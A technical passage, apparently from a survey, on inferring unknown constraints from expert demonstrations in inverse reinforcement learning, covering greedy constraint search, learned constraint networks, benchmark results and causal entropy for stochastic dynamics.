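The search discards any candidate that a demonstration violates and adds the one with the largest eliminated mass to the estimated constraint set $\hat C$. It then deletes the forbidden actions from the MDP and runs both passes again, which is necessary because different candidates can eliminate many of the same trajectories. For example, if almost everyone who uses an approach road also crosses the bridge, closing the road eliminates very little once the bridge is closed.

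The demonstrations affect the choice only by ruling candidates out. The masses in the first round depend only on the nominal model, so an observer can calculate them before seeing any behaviour. Stocking and colleagues suggest using this for real-time inference. In their example, an automated car follows another car that suddenly swerves, and infers an obstacle in the road before its own sensors can detect it.

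### Empty states

Scobee and Sastry call a state with no legal action left an empty state. Forbidding a state always empties it, and forbidding an action empties any state where it was the only choice. The actions that they add to the constraint set to keep the expert out of such dead ends are

$$C_{\text{empty}} = \{(s,a) \mid P(s' \mid s,a) = 1 \text{ for some empty state } s'\}.$$

Repeating this step must come to an end, because each round removes at least one action from a finite list.

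Suppose a one-way road runs through junctions $j_1$, $j_2$ and $j_3$ to a bridge, and the only side street leaves from $j_1$. If the bridge closes, the road from $j_3$ to the bridge becomes useless, so $j_3$ has no usable exit. Then $j_2$ has none either, because it leads only to $j_3$. At $j_1$ the driver can no longer go straight on but can still take the side street, so the closure removes no options before $j_1$. If the driver's starting point had also lost every exit, no trip would be possible, and a single recorded trip would be enough to reject the closure.

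The spread doesn't change a candidate's score when every trip must reach the goal. A trip that enters $j_2$ can reach the goal only over the bridge, so the forward pass has already counted it. The recursion for $Z_t(s)$ also handles dead ends automatically, since a sum over no actions is zero and the policy then gives no probability to any action that leads there. Listing the extra actions is still useful to a planner that must avoid getting trapped.

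### How much probability a greedy search covers

Choosing constraints in this way is an instance of the maximum coverage problem, in which one chooses a fixed number of sets from an overlapping collection so that together they cover as much weight as possible. Here the elements are trajectories, weighted by their probabilities under the nominal model, and each candidate constraint covers the trajectories it would eliminate. Maximum coverage is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds the best choice.

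The greedy method is nevertheless guaranteed to come fairly close. Let $m^*$ be the largest mass that any $i$ candidates could eliminate together, and let $m$ be the mass eliminated so far. The best $i$ candidates would cover at least $m^* - m$ of what is still uncovered, so at least one of them would cover a share $1/i$ of that gap. The greedy step covers at least as much. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction $(i-1)/i$ of the gap, and after $i$ steps

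$$m(\hat C) \ge \left(1 - \left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^i\right) m^*.$$

The factor is 1 for one constraint, 0.75 for two and 0.704 for three. As $i$ grows, it falls towards $1 - 1/e$, or 0.632. Scobee and Sastry take the bound from Hochbaum and Pathria's *Analysis of the greedy approach in problems of maximum k‐coverage* (1998), which also shows that the guarantee weakens only gradually if each step finds a nearly best candidate. For example, if every step achieves at least 90 per cent of the best available gain, the result is at least $1 - e^{-0.9}$, or 0.593, times the optimum. This is useful when a model is so large that one can only estimate the masses.

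The bound applies to the amount of probability eliminated and does not guarantee that the constraints are correct. Suppose that two bridges each carry 40 per cent of nominal trips and no trip uses both. A ring road carries 41 per cent, of which 21 go on to the first bridge and 20 to the second. Both bridges then close while the ring road stays open, but every recorded trip avoids all three. The greedy search closes the ring road first, because 41 is more than 40, and then the second bridge, eliminating 61 per cent of nominal trips in total. Closing the two bridges would have eliminated 80 per cent, so the search achieves about 76 per cent of the optimum, just above the guaranteed 75 per cent. Yet the constraint on the ring road is false. A third step would add the first bridge but would not remove the ring road.

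An observer could avoid this error by comparing whole sets of constraints and penalising larger sets, as in Liu and colleagues' version of the task, but only when there are few enough sets to compare.

### When to stop

Scobee and Sastry stop when the next constraint would reduce the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the model by no more than a threshold $d$. If $m_i$ is the candidate's eliminated mass in the current model, the reduction is

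$$D(P_\mathcal{D} \,\|\, P_{\hat C}) - D(P_\mathcal{D} \,\|\, P_{\hat C \cup C_i}) = -\log(1 - m_i).$$

This is the gain in log-likelihood per demonstration. A threshold of 0.1 nats, used in both experiments, requires a constraint to eliminate more than $1 - e^{-0.1}$, or 9.5 per cent, of the remaining probability.

In the example with three roads and five trips, all on the second road, closing the first road reduces the KL divergence from 1.41 to 0.31 nats, and then closing the third reduces it to zero. Both reductions exceed the threshold of 0.1, so the search adds both closures and stops because only the second road is left. A threshold of 0.5 would have excluded the weakly supported closure of the third road.

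Scobee and Sastry chose the KL divergence because, unlike the likelihood of the whole dataset, it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. But the amount of evidence does depend on that number, so a fixed threshold is lax for a small dataset and strict for a large one. Suppose the current model is correct and an open road carries just enough traffic to meet the threshold $d$. The probability that none of $N$ trips uses the road is $e^{-dN}$. With $d = 0.1$, this is 37 per cent for ten trips, 0.7 per cent for fifty and 0.005 per cent for a hundred. By contrast, the prior that gave each road a 5 per cent chance of being closed required a total gain of 2.94 nats, however many trips there were. A threshold of 0.1 per trip requires less than that for up to 29 trips, and more for larger samples.

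The rule can also stop too early, because it judges one candidate at a time. For example, suppose ten side streets each carry 9 per cent of nominal trips, no trip uses more than one, and an expert makes a hundred trips without using any of them. Closing the first street would gain only 0.094 nats per trip, so the search stops immediately and reports no constraints. Closing all ten would gain 2.3 nats per trip. A large obstacle on a fine grid can cause the same problem if the traffic it blocks would have spread over many cells.

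### The grid experiment

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid. An agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right corner, moving to any of the eight neighbouring cells. Its reward is minus the distance travelled. Some cells produce a feature labelled green or blue. The true environment contained constraints of all three types, none of which were in the nominal model.

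The main run used a threshold of 0.1 and 100 demonstrations sampled from the true environment. The search first found a forbidden feature and then a forbidden action. *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee, 2020) shows the estimate again at six constraints, when it also includes four states. All six were true constraints.

The true environment also banned the diagonal move up and to the left, but the search never identified this ban. The goal lies to the right along the bottom edge, so an agent has almost no reason to make this move even when it is allowed. No demonstration used the move, but the stopping rule implies that it must also have been rare under the final model, appearing in fewer than about one in ten of the predicted trajectories. Demonstrations from an agent with a goal in the opposite corner might have revealed the ban quickly.

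They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten independent samples for each setting, and measured the false positive rate, the share of inferred constraints that were not true ones. Lower thresholds produced more false positives, and more demonstrations produced fewer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints fitted the demonstrations very closely but many were false, so a small KL divergence is poor evidence that the constraints are right.

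The experiment tests the search well, but it is an easy test of the model because the demonstrations came from the same MaxEnt distribution that the search assumes, with the correct reward. Only the constraints were left to explain. Scobee and Sastry also judged 0.1 to be a good compromise on a grid where they knew the true constraints, which someone working on a new problem would not know. The false positive rate also does not count constraints that the search misses, such as the diagonal move.

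### People walking round an obstacle

In the second experiment, 16 volunteers walked across a floor with an obstacle in the middle. The nominal model was the baseline from the empty floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into cells one foot square and converted each path into a sequence of cells. This time they used only states as candidate constraints, because the observer had no other features and assumed that people could move freely in any direction. They kept the threshold of 0.1.

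The search found the obstacle but marked only some of its cells. Blocking those was enough to make the model unlikely to visit the rest. The search would have needed a lower threshold to mark the others, at the risk of adding more false constraints. It had already added three, in cells where the floor was clear.

To examine the three false constraints more closely, Scobee's dissertation compares the paths predicted with the true obstacle to those predicted with the inferred constraints. The inferred constraints match the volunteers' paths better. They shift more of the predicted traffic to the left of the obstacle, where people walked more often than the model had predicted. Scobee concludes that the algorithm was maximising the likelihood as intended, and that the model left out some bias in human behaviour.

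The volunteers may simply have preferred to pass on the left. The baseline could easily have missed such a preference, because people crossing an empty floor have no obstacle to pass. The search could change only which cells were open, so it could fit the pattern only by blocking clear floor. Collecting more paths would correct this only if somebody eventually stepped on the three cells. A robot that relied on the result would avoid the obstacle, but also three cells of floor that it could safely use.

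### Turning continuous motion into a table

The method needs a finite table of states and actions, so continuous motion has to be approximated, for example by treating walking as a series of one-foot steps. On an open floor, it is reasonable to let a walker move from any cell to the next. A pendulum's moves are more restricted, because when it is swinging quickly in one direction it can't immediately reverse. Stocking and colleagues therefore simulate the physics. They divide the pendulum's angle and angular velocity into ten intervals each, which gives 100 cells. For each cell and each possible torque, they start a simulation at the centre of the cell, hold the torque constant for a fixed time and record the cell where the pendulum ends up. They also record every candidate region it passes through on the way, so that a long step can't jump over a forbidden one.

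The table is approximate because a pendulum that starts near the edge of a cell may follow a different path from one that starts at its centre. Stocking and colleagues still report accurate inference on this pendulum and on a four-dimensional one, which they chose as a model of human standing posture. In the two-dimensional tests, the true forbidden region exactly matched one of the 100 candidate cells, which would rarely happen with real constraints.

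The table also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At ten intervals per dimension, four dimensions need 10,000 cells. A robot arm with six joints, each with an angle and a velocity, would need a trillion.

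## Learned constraint functions for continuous problems

The greedy search needs a finite list of candidate constraints, but a continuous problem has infinitely many states to forbid, because positions, speeds and joint angles can take infinitely many values. Dividing the state space into cells would make the list finite, but the table of cells would be far too large for HalfCheetah and Ant, two simulated robots that researchers often use for tests. HalfCheetah has 18 state dimensions and Ant has 113.

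Treating every point as a separate candidate doesn't work either. An unconstrained expert has zero probability of visiting any exact point, so forbidding one removes no probability mass. Forbidding every point that the demonstrations miss would leave only the recorded points. The observer needs to extend the evidence about one state to its neighbours. A list of candidate regions does this by grouping states in advance, and a neural network does it by giving similar scores to similar states.

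### Scoring each step

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Its output lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means that the step is allowed. The score of a whole trajectory is the product of the scores of its steps:

$$\zeta_\theta(\xi) = \prod_t \zeta_\theta(s_t, a_t).$$

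A constraint set gives each trajectory a 1 if it obeys the constraints and a 0 if it doesn't. Putting the product in place of this yes-or-no test gives the average log-likelihood of $N$ demonstrations:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \big[\beta R(\xi_i) + \log \zeta_\theta(\xi_i)\big] - \log Z_\theta, \qquad Z_\theta = \int e^{\beta R(\xi)}\, \zeta_\theta(\xi)\, d\xi.$$

If every score is 0 or 1, this is the earlier likelihood with the sum over trajectories replaced by an integral. An intermediate score has the same effect on a trajectory's weight as a penalty of $-\log \zeta_\theta(s,a)/\beta$ on the reward for that step. At $\beta = 1$, a score of 0.5 is equivalent to a penalty of 0.69, and a score of 0.01 to a penalty of 4.6. The network therefore represents a penalty that becomes a ban only as the score approaches zero.

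### Comparing the expert with the model

Training adjusts the weights in the direction that raises the likelihood most quickly. The reward of the demonstrations doesn't depend on $\theta$, so its gradient is zero. Differentiating $\log Z_\theta$ gives an average over the model's own trajectories, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\xi_i) - \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\xi)\big],$$

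where $P_\theta(\xi) = e^{\beta R(\xi)} \zeta_\theta(\xi) / Z_\theta$. The first term raises the scores of steps that the expert takes. The second lowers the scores of steps that the model expects. The two cancel wherever the expert and the model behave alike.

Suppose that the three roads of 2, 3 and 4 km start with the same score, $\beta$ is 1, and every recorded trip uses the middle road. The gradient for the logarithm of each road's score is its observed share of trips minus its predicted share. This is $-0.665$ for the short road, $0.755$ for the middle road and $-0.090$ for the long road, so the short road's score falls fastest. Once that score is close to zero, the model predicts 27 per cent of trips on the long road, and the long road's negative gradient triples in size. With enough training, both unused roads close, which is the same overfitting as before.

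To discourage it, Anwar and colleagues add a term that favours scores near 1:

$$-\delta \sum_{\xi} \big(1 - \zeta_\theta(\xi)\big), \qquad 0 \le \delta < 1,$$

where the sum covers both the demonstrations and the model's trajectories. They describe the aim as finding the smallest number of constraints that explains the data. But the term may be too weak for this. If one averages it over the model's trajectories, as the gradient does, it multiplies the downward push from each of them by $1 - \delta\,\zeta_\theta(\xi)$. With $\delta = 0.5$, this halves the push when the score is near 1 and has almost no effect when the score is near 0. It can slow down the closure of the long road but can't prevent it, whereas a fixed charge of 2.94 nats per closure kept that road open after five trips. In a network that shares its weights among many states, upward pushes from nearby demonstrations offer some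 further protection.

### Training a policy under the current constraints

The second term of the gradient requires trajectories from a MaxEnt expert who obeys the current constraints. Anwar and colleagues produce them by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error in a simulator. The method alternates between training a policy under the current scores and updating the scores by comparing that policy's trajectories with the demonstrations. Each policy solves

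$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\xi)] + \frac{1}{\beta} H(\pi) - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[1 - \zeta_\theta(\xi)\big] - \epsilon\Big).$$

The entropy term $H(\pi)$ keeps the policy from settling on a single best trajectory. $\epsilon$ is the upper limit on the average of $1 - \zeta_\theta(\xi)$ over the policy's trajectories. The penalty $\lambda$ rises while the average exceeds this limit and falls while it is below.

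Anwar and colleagues want a hard constraint, which would mean a budget of zero. But their network ends in a sigmoid, whose output is always strictly between 0 and 1, so every trajectory has a positive cost and no policy can meet that budget. They therefore use a soft constraint with a very small positive budget.

The costs also accumulate over long trajectories. If a network gives every step of a 1,000-step run a score of 0.999, the whole run has a score of only 0.37 and a cost of 0.63. Reducing the cost to 0.01 would require an average score of 0.99999 per step. A policy that meets this budget can still break the constraint by entering a region with a score near zero on about one run in a hundred, if its other runs have almost no cost.

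The experiments depart further from the theory. In the published settings, the budget and the entropy weight $1/\beta$ are both 0.0. With a budget of exactly zero, $\lambda$ would keep rising throughout training. Training also aims for a perfect optimiser instead of the MaxEnt expert in the gradient, because there is no entropy term. Good experimental results would therefore support the general approach more than the exact likelihood.

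In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) object to scoring a whole trajectory by the product of its step scores. One unfamiliar step can make a run look unsafe, so the agent may become overcautious and never learn how to get back to safety. They also warn of the opposite error, where a high-reward run looks promising even though the network scores many of its steps at about 0.5. Their method, SafeQIL, evaluates one action at a time and aims to keep the estimated value of an action in an unfamiliar state below that of the action in the nearest demonstrated state.

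### Reusing old trajectories

Training a new policy after every update of the scores would be slow. Anwar and colleagues instead make up to ten updates with trajectories from the same policy, and correct for the fact that the policy is out of date. If $\bar\theta$ denotes the weights when they trained the policy, each sampled step counts with an importance weight of

$$\omega(s,a) = \frac{\zeta_\theta(s,a)}{\zeta_{\bar\theta}(s,a)}.$$

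If the score of crossing a bridge has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4, each recorded crossing counts half as much. The correction is approximate because it leaves the weights of steps on the roads beyond the bridge unchanged, though they should fall too, since fewer drivers would now reach those roads. The derivation also assumes that the partition function has barely changed since the last policy.

Both approximations get worse as the scores change, so the method stops updating and trains a new policy once the old and new distributions are too far apart. It measures the distance by the KL divergence in both directions. Writing $\omega(\xi)$ for the product of the weights along a trajectory and $\bar\omega$ for its average over the old trajectories, the divergence from old to new is

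$$D(P_{\bar\theta} \,\|\, P_\theta) = \log \bar\omega - \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P_{\bar\theta}}[\log \omega(\xi)].$$

Anwar and colleagues use an upper bound of $2\log\bar\omega$ for this direction, which can't be right in general. If half of the trajectories keep their scores and the other half have theirs halved, $\bar\omega$ is 0.75 and the bound is $-0.58$, but the true divergence is 0.06. A check based on this bound never stops the updates when scores have fallen on average. Their bound for the opposite direction is valid, and it has a limit of 2.5 nats. They also switched off the importance weights, the stopping rule or both in tests on HalfCheetah, and found that both were important to the method's success.

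### Tests on simulated robots

The first test is a small grid with a rectangular track, where an agent earns 3 points each time it moves onto a tile marked with a dollar. The designer wants it to drive clockwise. An agent trained only to maximize reward moves back and forth at one tile and earns more than the expert does by driving laps. From a single demonstration of 200 steps, the method learned constraints that prevented this back-and-forth movement.

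The other tests use HalfCheetah and Ant. Both robots earn reward for distance in any direction, and both find it easier to move backwards. The true constraint forbids every position with $x < -3$, so the expert has to go forwards. Anwar and colleagues recorded 10 demonstrations of 1,000 steps for HalfCheetah and 45 of 500 steps for Ant. They compared their method with two others:

- A binary classifier learns to tell expert trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent, and then serves as the constraint function.
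- An adversarial method, adapted from a popular imitation algorithm called GAIL, trains the classifier and the policy against each other and adds $\log \zeta$ to the reward.

The maximum likelihood method and the adversarial method both reached the expert's level of reward, and the binary classifier did much worse.

The methods differed more when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned from Ant to two new agents. One was an Ant with two of its four legs disabled. The other was Point, a simple robot whose reward encourages it to circle the origin at a distance of 10 units. Only agents that used the maximum likelihood constraints reached the expert's level. The constraints from the other two methods probably ruled out too much, since agents that used them committed no violations but earned less than an agent that ignored the constraints, even though a violation ended that agent's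 run.

This is good evidence that the learned function can do more than copy the expert's behaviour. The adversarial method had imitated Ant equally well, and only the transfer test showed that its constraints were excessive. But the true constraint was just a threshold on one coordinate. For Point, which doesn't have Ant's joints, Anwar and colleagues also retrained the network on the $x$ and $y$ coordinates alone, so the network didn't have to learn that the constraint depended on position.

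### Candidate regions without a trained constraint network

An observer who can list plausible constraints doesn't need to learn a constraint function. The difficulty is then computing each candidate's eliminated mass when the motion is continuous. Stocking and colleagues did this with the table of simulated transitions described above, and tested how fine the table must be. They used 100 candidates and 65 pendulum trajectories for each of two forbidden regions. With a suitable time step, the true region ranked among the five most likely after nine demonstrations for all tables of between 100 and 1,600 cells.

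More cells made the simulated motion more accurate, but using more than 400 barely improved the inference. The observer needs to know only which regions an unconstrained expert would enter, so small errors in the path often don't matter. The time step mattered more for the coarsest table. With a step of 0.2 seconds, the pendulum often couldn't leave its cell before the step ended, so the model wrongly kept it in place.

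Stocking and colleagues' four-dimensional pendulum, which can also change its length, needed only 2,500 cells because they divided each velocity into five intervals. The true region didn't line up with the candidates this time, but after five demonstrations the two most likely candidates still closely matched it. The calculation took about five minutes on one processor core. They hope to use such models to find painful or restricted joint positions from the way people with back pain stand up.

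Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces*, avoid the table's errors by sampling. They use reinforcement learning to train a policy that approximates the unconstrained MaxEnt expert, then run it many times. The share of runs that enter a candidate region estimates that region's eliminated mass. With 10,000 runs, the chance of a sampling error above 2 percentage points is below 0.07 per cent for each region, however many dimensions the state has. This bound does not cover errors in the policy.

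The policy must be able to represent several strategies at once, because a MaxEnt expert would sometimes pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. Most reinforcement learning methods for continuous actions sample from a bell curve around one preferred action, so they tend to learn only one strategy. Stocking and colleagues therefore restrict the policy to a fixed set of actions, such as five levels of torque for the pendulum, and let it assign any probability to each.

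Sampling is also difficult when the expert is nearly optimal, because almost all runs then follow the best path and few show the alternatives that a constrained expert might take. The solution is to sample with a lower rationality parameter $\beta_s$ and correct for the expert's true value $\beta_d$. If $Z_s(C)$ and $Z_d(C)$ are the corresponding partition functions under a constraint $C$, then

$$\frac{Z_d(C)}{Z_s(C)} = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{(\beta_d - \beta_s) R(\xi)}\big],$$

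where the average covers the sampled runs that obey $C$. If the two parameters are far apart, a few runs with high rewards can dominate this average, so it may need many more samples.

On the pendulum, sampling and the table were about equally accurate when the forbidden region was near a stable resting position. Sampling was better for a region where the motion is unstable, because small errors in the table grow quickly there.

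Stocking and colleagues also tested the sampling method on a person steering a one-tenth scale car around an obstacle. They divided the road into 28 candidate regions and sampled 1,000 runs in advance. After each of seven drives, they removed the regions the car had entered and picked the most likely of the rest. This step is fast enough to use while driving. In three drives it selected the region that best matched the obstacle. In the other four it selected the neighbouring one, because the driver had turned earlier than necessary and the method cannot distinguish a safety margin from a larger obstacle.

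The choice between a list of candidate constraints and a trained constraint network depends on how the observer will use the result. A named region from a list is easy to interpret, and another planner can use it directly. A network can represent shapes that nobody thought to list, but Anwar and colleagues' method needs the demonstrations throughout training, so it can't compute the constraint before they are available.

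### A common benchmark

The early papers each used their own tasks. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a shared set of tasks and a new method. Five tasks use simulated robots. In most of them, the robot can earn more reward by moving in one direction, and a constraint limits how far it may go. Two others simulate motorway driving, with surrounding traffic taken from recordings on German motorways. The experts are agents trained with knowledge of the true constraints, because nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers follow.

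The new method addresses a weakness of a single score. A score of 0.5 could mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is hardly any. Liu and colleagues' variational method gives each step a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution over numbers between 0 and 1 with two positive parameters. For example, Beta(2, 2) and Beta(20, 20) both have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.08. The network outputs the two parameters for each step, and training maximises

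$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(\mathcal{D} \mid \zeta)\big] - D\big(q(\zeta) \,\|\, p(\zeta)\big).$$

Here $q$ is the learned distribution over scores and $p$ is a prior. The first term rewards scores that explain the demonstrations, and the second keeps $q$ close to $p$ unless the data support a change. During policy training, the method draws scores from $q$ and requires the agent to respect them. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the agent more careful where the constraint is uncertain.

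They evaluate the agent trained under the learned constraints, not the constraints themselves. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the agent breaks the true constraint, and the feasible reward is the reward it collects before any violation. The table gives the average feasible reward, with the violation rate in brackets. The MaxEnt column gives the results for Anwar and colleagues' method.

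| Task | True constraint | Classifier | Adversarial | MaxEnt | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | $x \ge -3$ | 870 (47%) | 3,478 (0%) | 3,025 (40%) | 3,806 (0%) |
| Ant | $x \ge -3$ | 11,956 (0%) | 7,214 (0%) | 8,546 (0%) | 13,670 (2%) |
| Pendulum | $x \ge -0.015$ | 5.7 (58%) | 0.9 (100%) | 1.0 (73%) | 6.6 (39%) |
| Walker | $x \ge -3$ | 49 (0%) | 28 (0%) | 127 (19%) | 93 (7%) |
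| Swimmer | $x \le 0.5$ | 142 (84%) | 578 (42%) | 64 (88%) | 191 (59%) |
| Motorway speed | at most 40 m/s | −0.3 (33%) | −19.1 (14%) | 1.0 (31%) | −0.9 (24%) |
| Motorway distance | at least 20 m | 3.8 (33%) | −17.0 (19%) | 2.2 (41%) | 4.6 (31%) |

The variational method has a lower violation rate than the MaxEnt method on every task except Ant, and the highest reward on four of the seven. It is the best choice overall, but no method is consistently better than the others. Results also vary widely between runs. On Walker, for example, the variational method's mean reward is 93, with a standard deviation of 94. The adversarial method has the fewest violations on the motorway, but its rewards are very low, partly because the car often drives off the road.

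Anwar and colleagues had reported expert-level performance on HalfCheetah with the same threshold, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments their method breaks the constraint in 40 per cent of runs. Some of the gap may come from how the two papers count violations. Anwar and colleagues counted them per time step, so a brief excursion had little effect on their figure, while Liu and colleagues count a whole run as a violation if it breaks the constraint at any point. The stricter measure is more useful for a rule that the agent must never break.

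Neither measure shows whether the learned constraint is correct. Liu and colleagues tested this directly on a seven-by-seven grid with four sets of forbidden cells. Most methods produced agents that behaved much like the expert, but the learned sets differed greatly from the true ones and were usually too large. They conclude that the terms meant to keep the sets small had limited effect, which is consistent with the weakness of Anwar and colleagues' penalty on low scores.

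The motorway constraints are also less realistic than the traffic. Liu and colleagues tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, but many recorded cars were driving faster than that at the start, so they settled on 40 m/s (144 km/h). When they imposed the speed and distance constraints together, the violation rates stayed about the same but the rewards fell considerably.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

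Recent work has focused on learning without trial and error in a simulator. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, argue that existing methods often need extensive exploration, during which an agent may break the constraint it is trying to learn. Their method fits a model of the dynamics to the expert's recorded steps. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions, predicts the results, and keeps the variations that should earn more reward. The constraint network learns to mark these as forbidden.

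This is Chou and colleagues' original argument with learned dynamics, and it doesn't use the MaxEnt model. Zhang and colleagues prove that any variation that improves on the demonstration must break a constraint if the demonstration is globally optimal and the predictions are exact. Neither condition holds exactly in practice, so they treat the rule as approximate.

They also tried to recover the threshold itself on versions of HalfCheetah and Ant with the constraint $x \ge -3$. An observer who knows that the constraint is a threshold on $x$ can estimate it from one demonstration by finding the value that makes the demonstration locally optimal. They obtained $-2.98$ for HalfCheetah and $-2.05$ for Ant. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from fixed records, gave $-1.23$ and $-3.99$, although it had extra trajectories from Liu and colleagues' benchmark. The error on Ant shows that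 even a one-parameter constraint can be hard to locate when the demonstrations aren't quite optimal.

Zhang and colleagues then used a neural network in place of the known form and tested agents on five robot tasks, several closely related to the benchmark's. Violations were 35 to 97 per cent lower than with ICSDICE across the five tasks. On the blocked Ant task, violations fell from 82 to 15 steps in a run of 1,000, and the reward rose slightly, from 2,265 to 2,449. In four simple mazes, where one can compare the learned and true regions directly, their intersection averaged 71 per cent of their union, compared with 43 per cent for ICSDICE.

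These figures can't be compared directly with those in Liu and colleagues' table, because Zhang and colleagues count individual steps instead of whole runs and train on fixed datasets. They also don't compare their method with the variational one on these tasks, so it is unclear which is better. Anwar and colleagues' method is still a common baseline. *Inverse Logic-Constraint Learning from Temporally Constrained Demonstrations* (*ILCL*, 2025) uses it as one, and also tests whether learned constraints transfer to new, randomly generated environments.

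Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their likelihood is valid only for deterministic MDPs, and both methods from Stocking and colleagues also assume determinism. The benchmark's motorway tasks violate this assumption because other drivers can react differently in the same situation.

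## Why random dynamics require causal entropy

When actions have random outcomes, a trajectory's reward depends partly on the agent's choices and partly on luck. A driver who takes a mountain pass may find it clear or blocked by snow, but she controls only the choice of road. The MaxEnt formula weights whole trajectories by their reward, so it raises the probability of lucky outcomes as well as good decisions.

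The usual way to apply the formula to a stochastic MDP is to multiply each trajectory's weight by the probability of its outcomes:

$$P(\xi) \propto e^{\beta R(\xi)} \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Ziebart and colleagues proposed this trajectory model in 2008 as an approximation. It can be badly wrong even in a problem with only one decision.

### An agent that can choose its luck

Suppose the main road (action A) always gives a reward of −2. The mountain pass (action B) gives 0 if it is clear and −10 if it is snowed in, with equal probability, and the driver finds out which only after choosing it. With $\beta = 1$, the main road has a weight of $e^{-2} = 0.135$. The pass has a weight of 0.5 when clear and $0.5\,e^{-10}$, or about 0.00002, when snowed in. The trajectory model therefore predicts that she takes the pass with probability $0.500/0.635 = 0.787$.

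This is a strange prediction for someone who prefers higher rewards. The pass yields −5 on average, so a driver who took it 79 per cent of the time would average −4.36. She would do better by choosing her route with a coin toss, which would average −3.5. A higher $\beta$ is supposed to represent a more rational driver, but it makes the prediction worse. At $\beta = 2$, she takes the pass 96 per cent of the time. Even if the snow were more dangerous, and the reward of the snowed-in trajectory fell from −10 to −1,000, the prediction would still be 0.787, because that trajectory already has almost no weight.

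The error arises because the trajectory distribution has snow on only about one in 22,000 crossings of the pass, when the true rate is one in two. No driving policy could produce this distribution. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) states the general problem that the highest-entropy distribution over paths may not factor into a policy and the environment's dynamics.

Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the transition probabilities into the exponent, where each one becomes a "log cost". The model then treats the agent as able to obtain any possible outcome by giving up reward equal to minus the logarithm of its probability. At $\beta = 1$, this penalty is 0.69 units of reward for an even chance and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million chance. If a lottery ticket costs 1 unit and has a one-in-a-million chance of a prize worth 20, the model predicts that people buy the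 ticket 99 per cent of the time and almost always win. An observer who relied on this model and saw nobody buying tickets would conclude that something prevented them.

The formula that Ziebart and colleagues were approximating has a different fault, which is that it describes a driver who can foresee the weather, though she can't choose it. They imagined drawing the outcome of every possible action in advance, which makes the MDP deterministic, then applying the MaxEnt formula and averaging over the draws. The driver takes the pass with probability 0.881 on a clear day and 0.0003 on a snowy day, for an average of 0.441. The average is generally intractable to compute, so they assumed that the partition function is the same for every draw, but in this example it is 1.135 on clear days and 0.135 on snowy ones.

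Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the 2008 derivation heuristic and give a rigorous one. They show that the trajectory model is the distribution closest to the environment's dynamics, measured by KL divergence, among those that match the expert's average features. The closest distribution can still depart from the dynamics. For example, making the pass always clear adds only $\log 2 = 0.69$ nats to the divergence, the same logarithmic penalty that Gleave and Toyer describe.

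Snoswell and colleagues also note that the published algorithms compute this distribution only approximately when outcomes are random. The backward pass uses the trajectory model to find the policy, but the forward pass applies the true transition probabilities. In the example, snow would affect 39 per cent of trips in the forward pass, compared with 0.004 per cent in the exact trajectory distribution. The eliminated mass of a ban on the snowed-in state would therefore depend heavily on which calculation the observer used.

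### Causal entropy

Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, addressed the problem by changing which entropy the model maximises. Causal entropy is the summed entropy of the actions, each conditioned only on what the agent knew when it acted:

$$H(A \,\|\, S) = \sum_t H(A_t \mid S_{0:t}, A_{0:t-1}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, t)\Big].$$

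The second form applies when the policy depends only on the current state and time. In problems without an end, the sum can be infinite. Gleave and Toyer discount the later terms, while *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses the average entropy per step.

The double bar distinguishes causal entropy from ordinary conditional entropy, $H(A \mid S)$, which conditions each action on the whole sequence of states, including later ones. If a driver tosses a coin to choose her road, her choice has an entropy of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, when she makes it. But anyone who later sees her on the pass knows which road she took, so the conditional entropy is zero. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, note that conditional entropy can never exceed causal entropy, because information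 from the future can only reduce uncertainty.

The entropy of whole trajectories has the opposite problem, because it also includes uncertainty about the outcomes. For a fixed starting state and no discounting, Gleave and Toyer split it into two parts:

$$H(S, A) = \sum_t H(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t) + H(A \,\|\, S).$$

For the driver who tosses a coin, the choice of road contributes 0.69 nats and the weather another 0.35, since she meets uncertain weather on half her trips. Osa and colleagues call the weather's contribution "bonus entropy". Maximising the total would reward an agent for seeking places with unpredictable outcomes.

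### The soft Bellman equations

When the reward is known, the causal model describes an expert who maximises expected reward plus causal entropy, with a weight of $1/\beta$ on the entropy:

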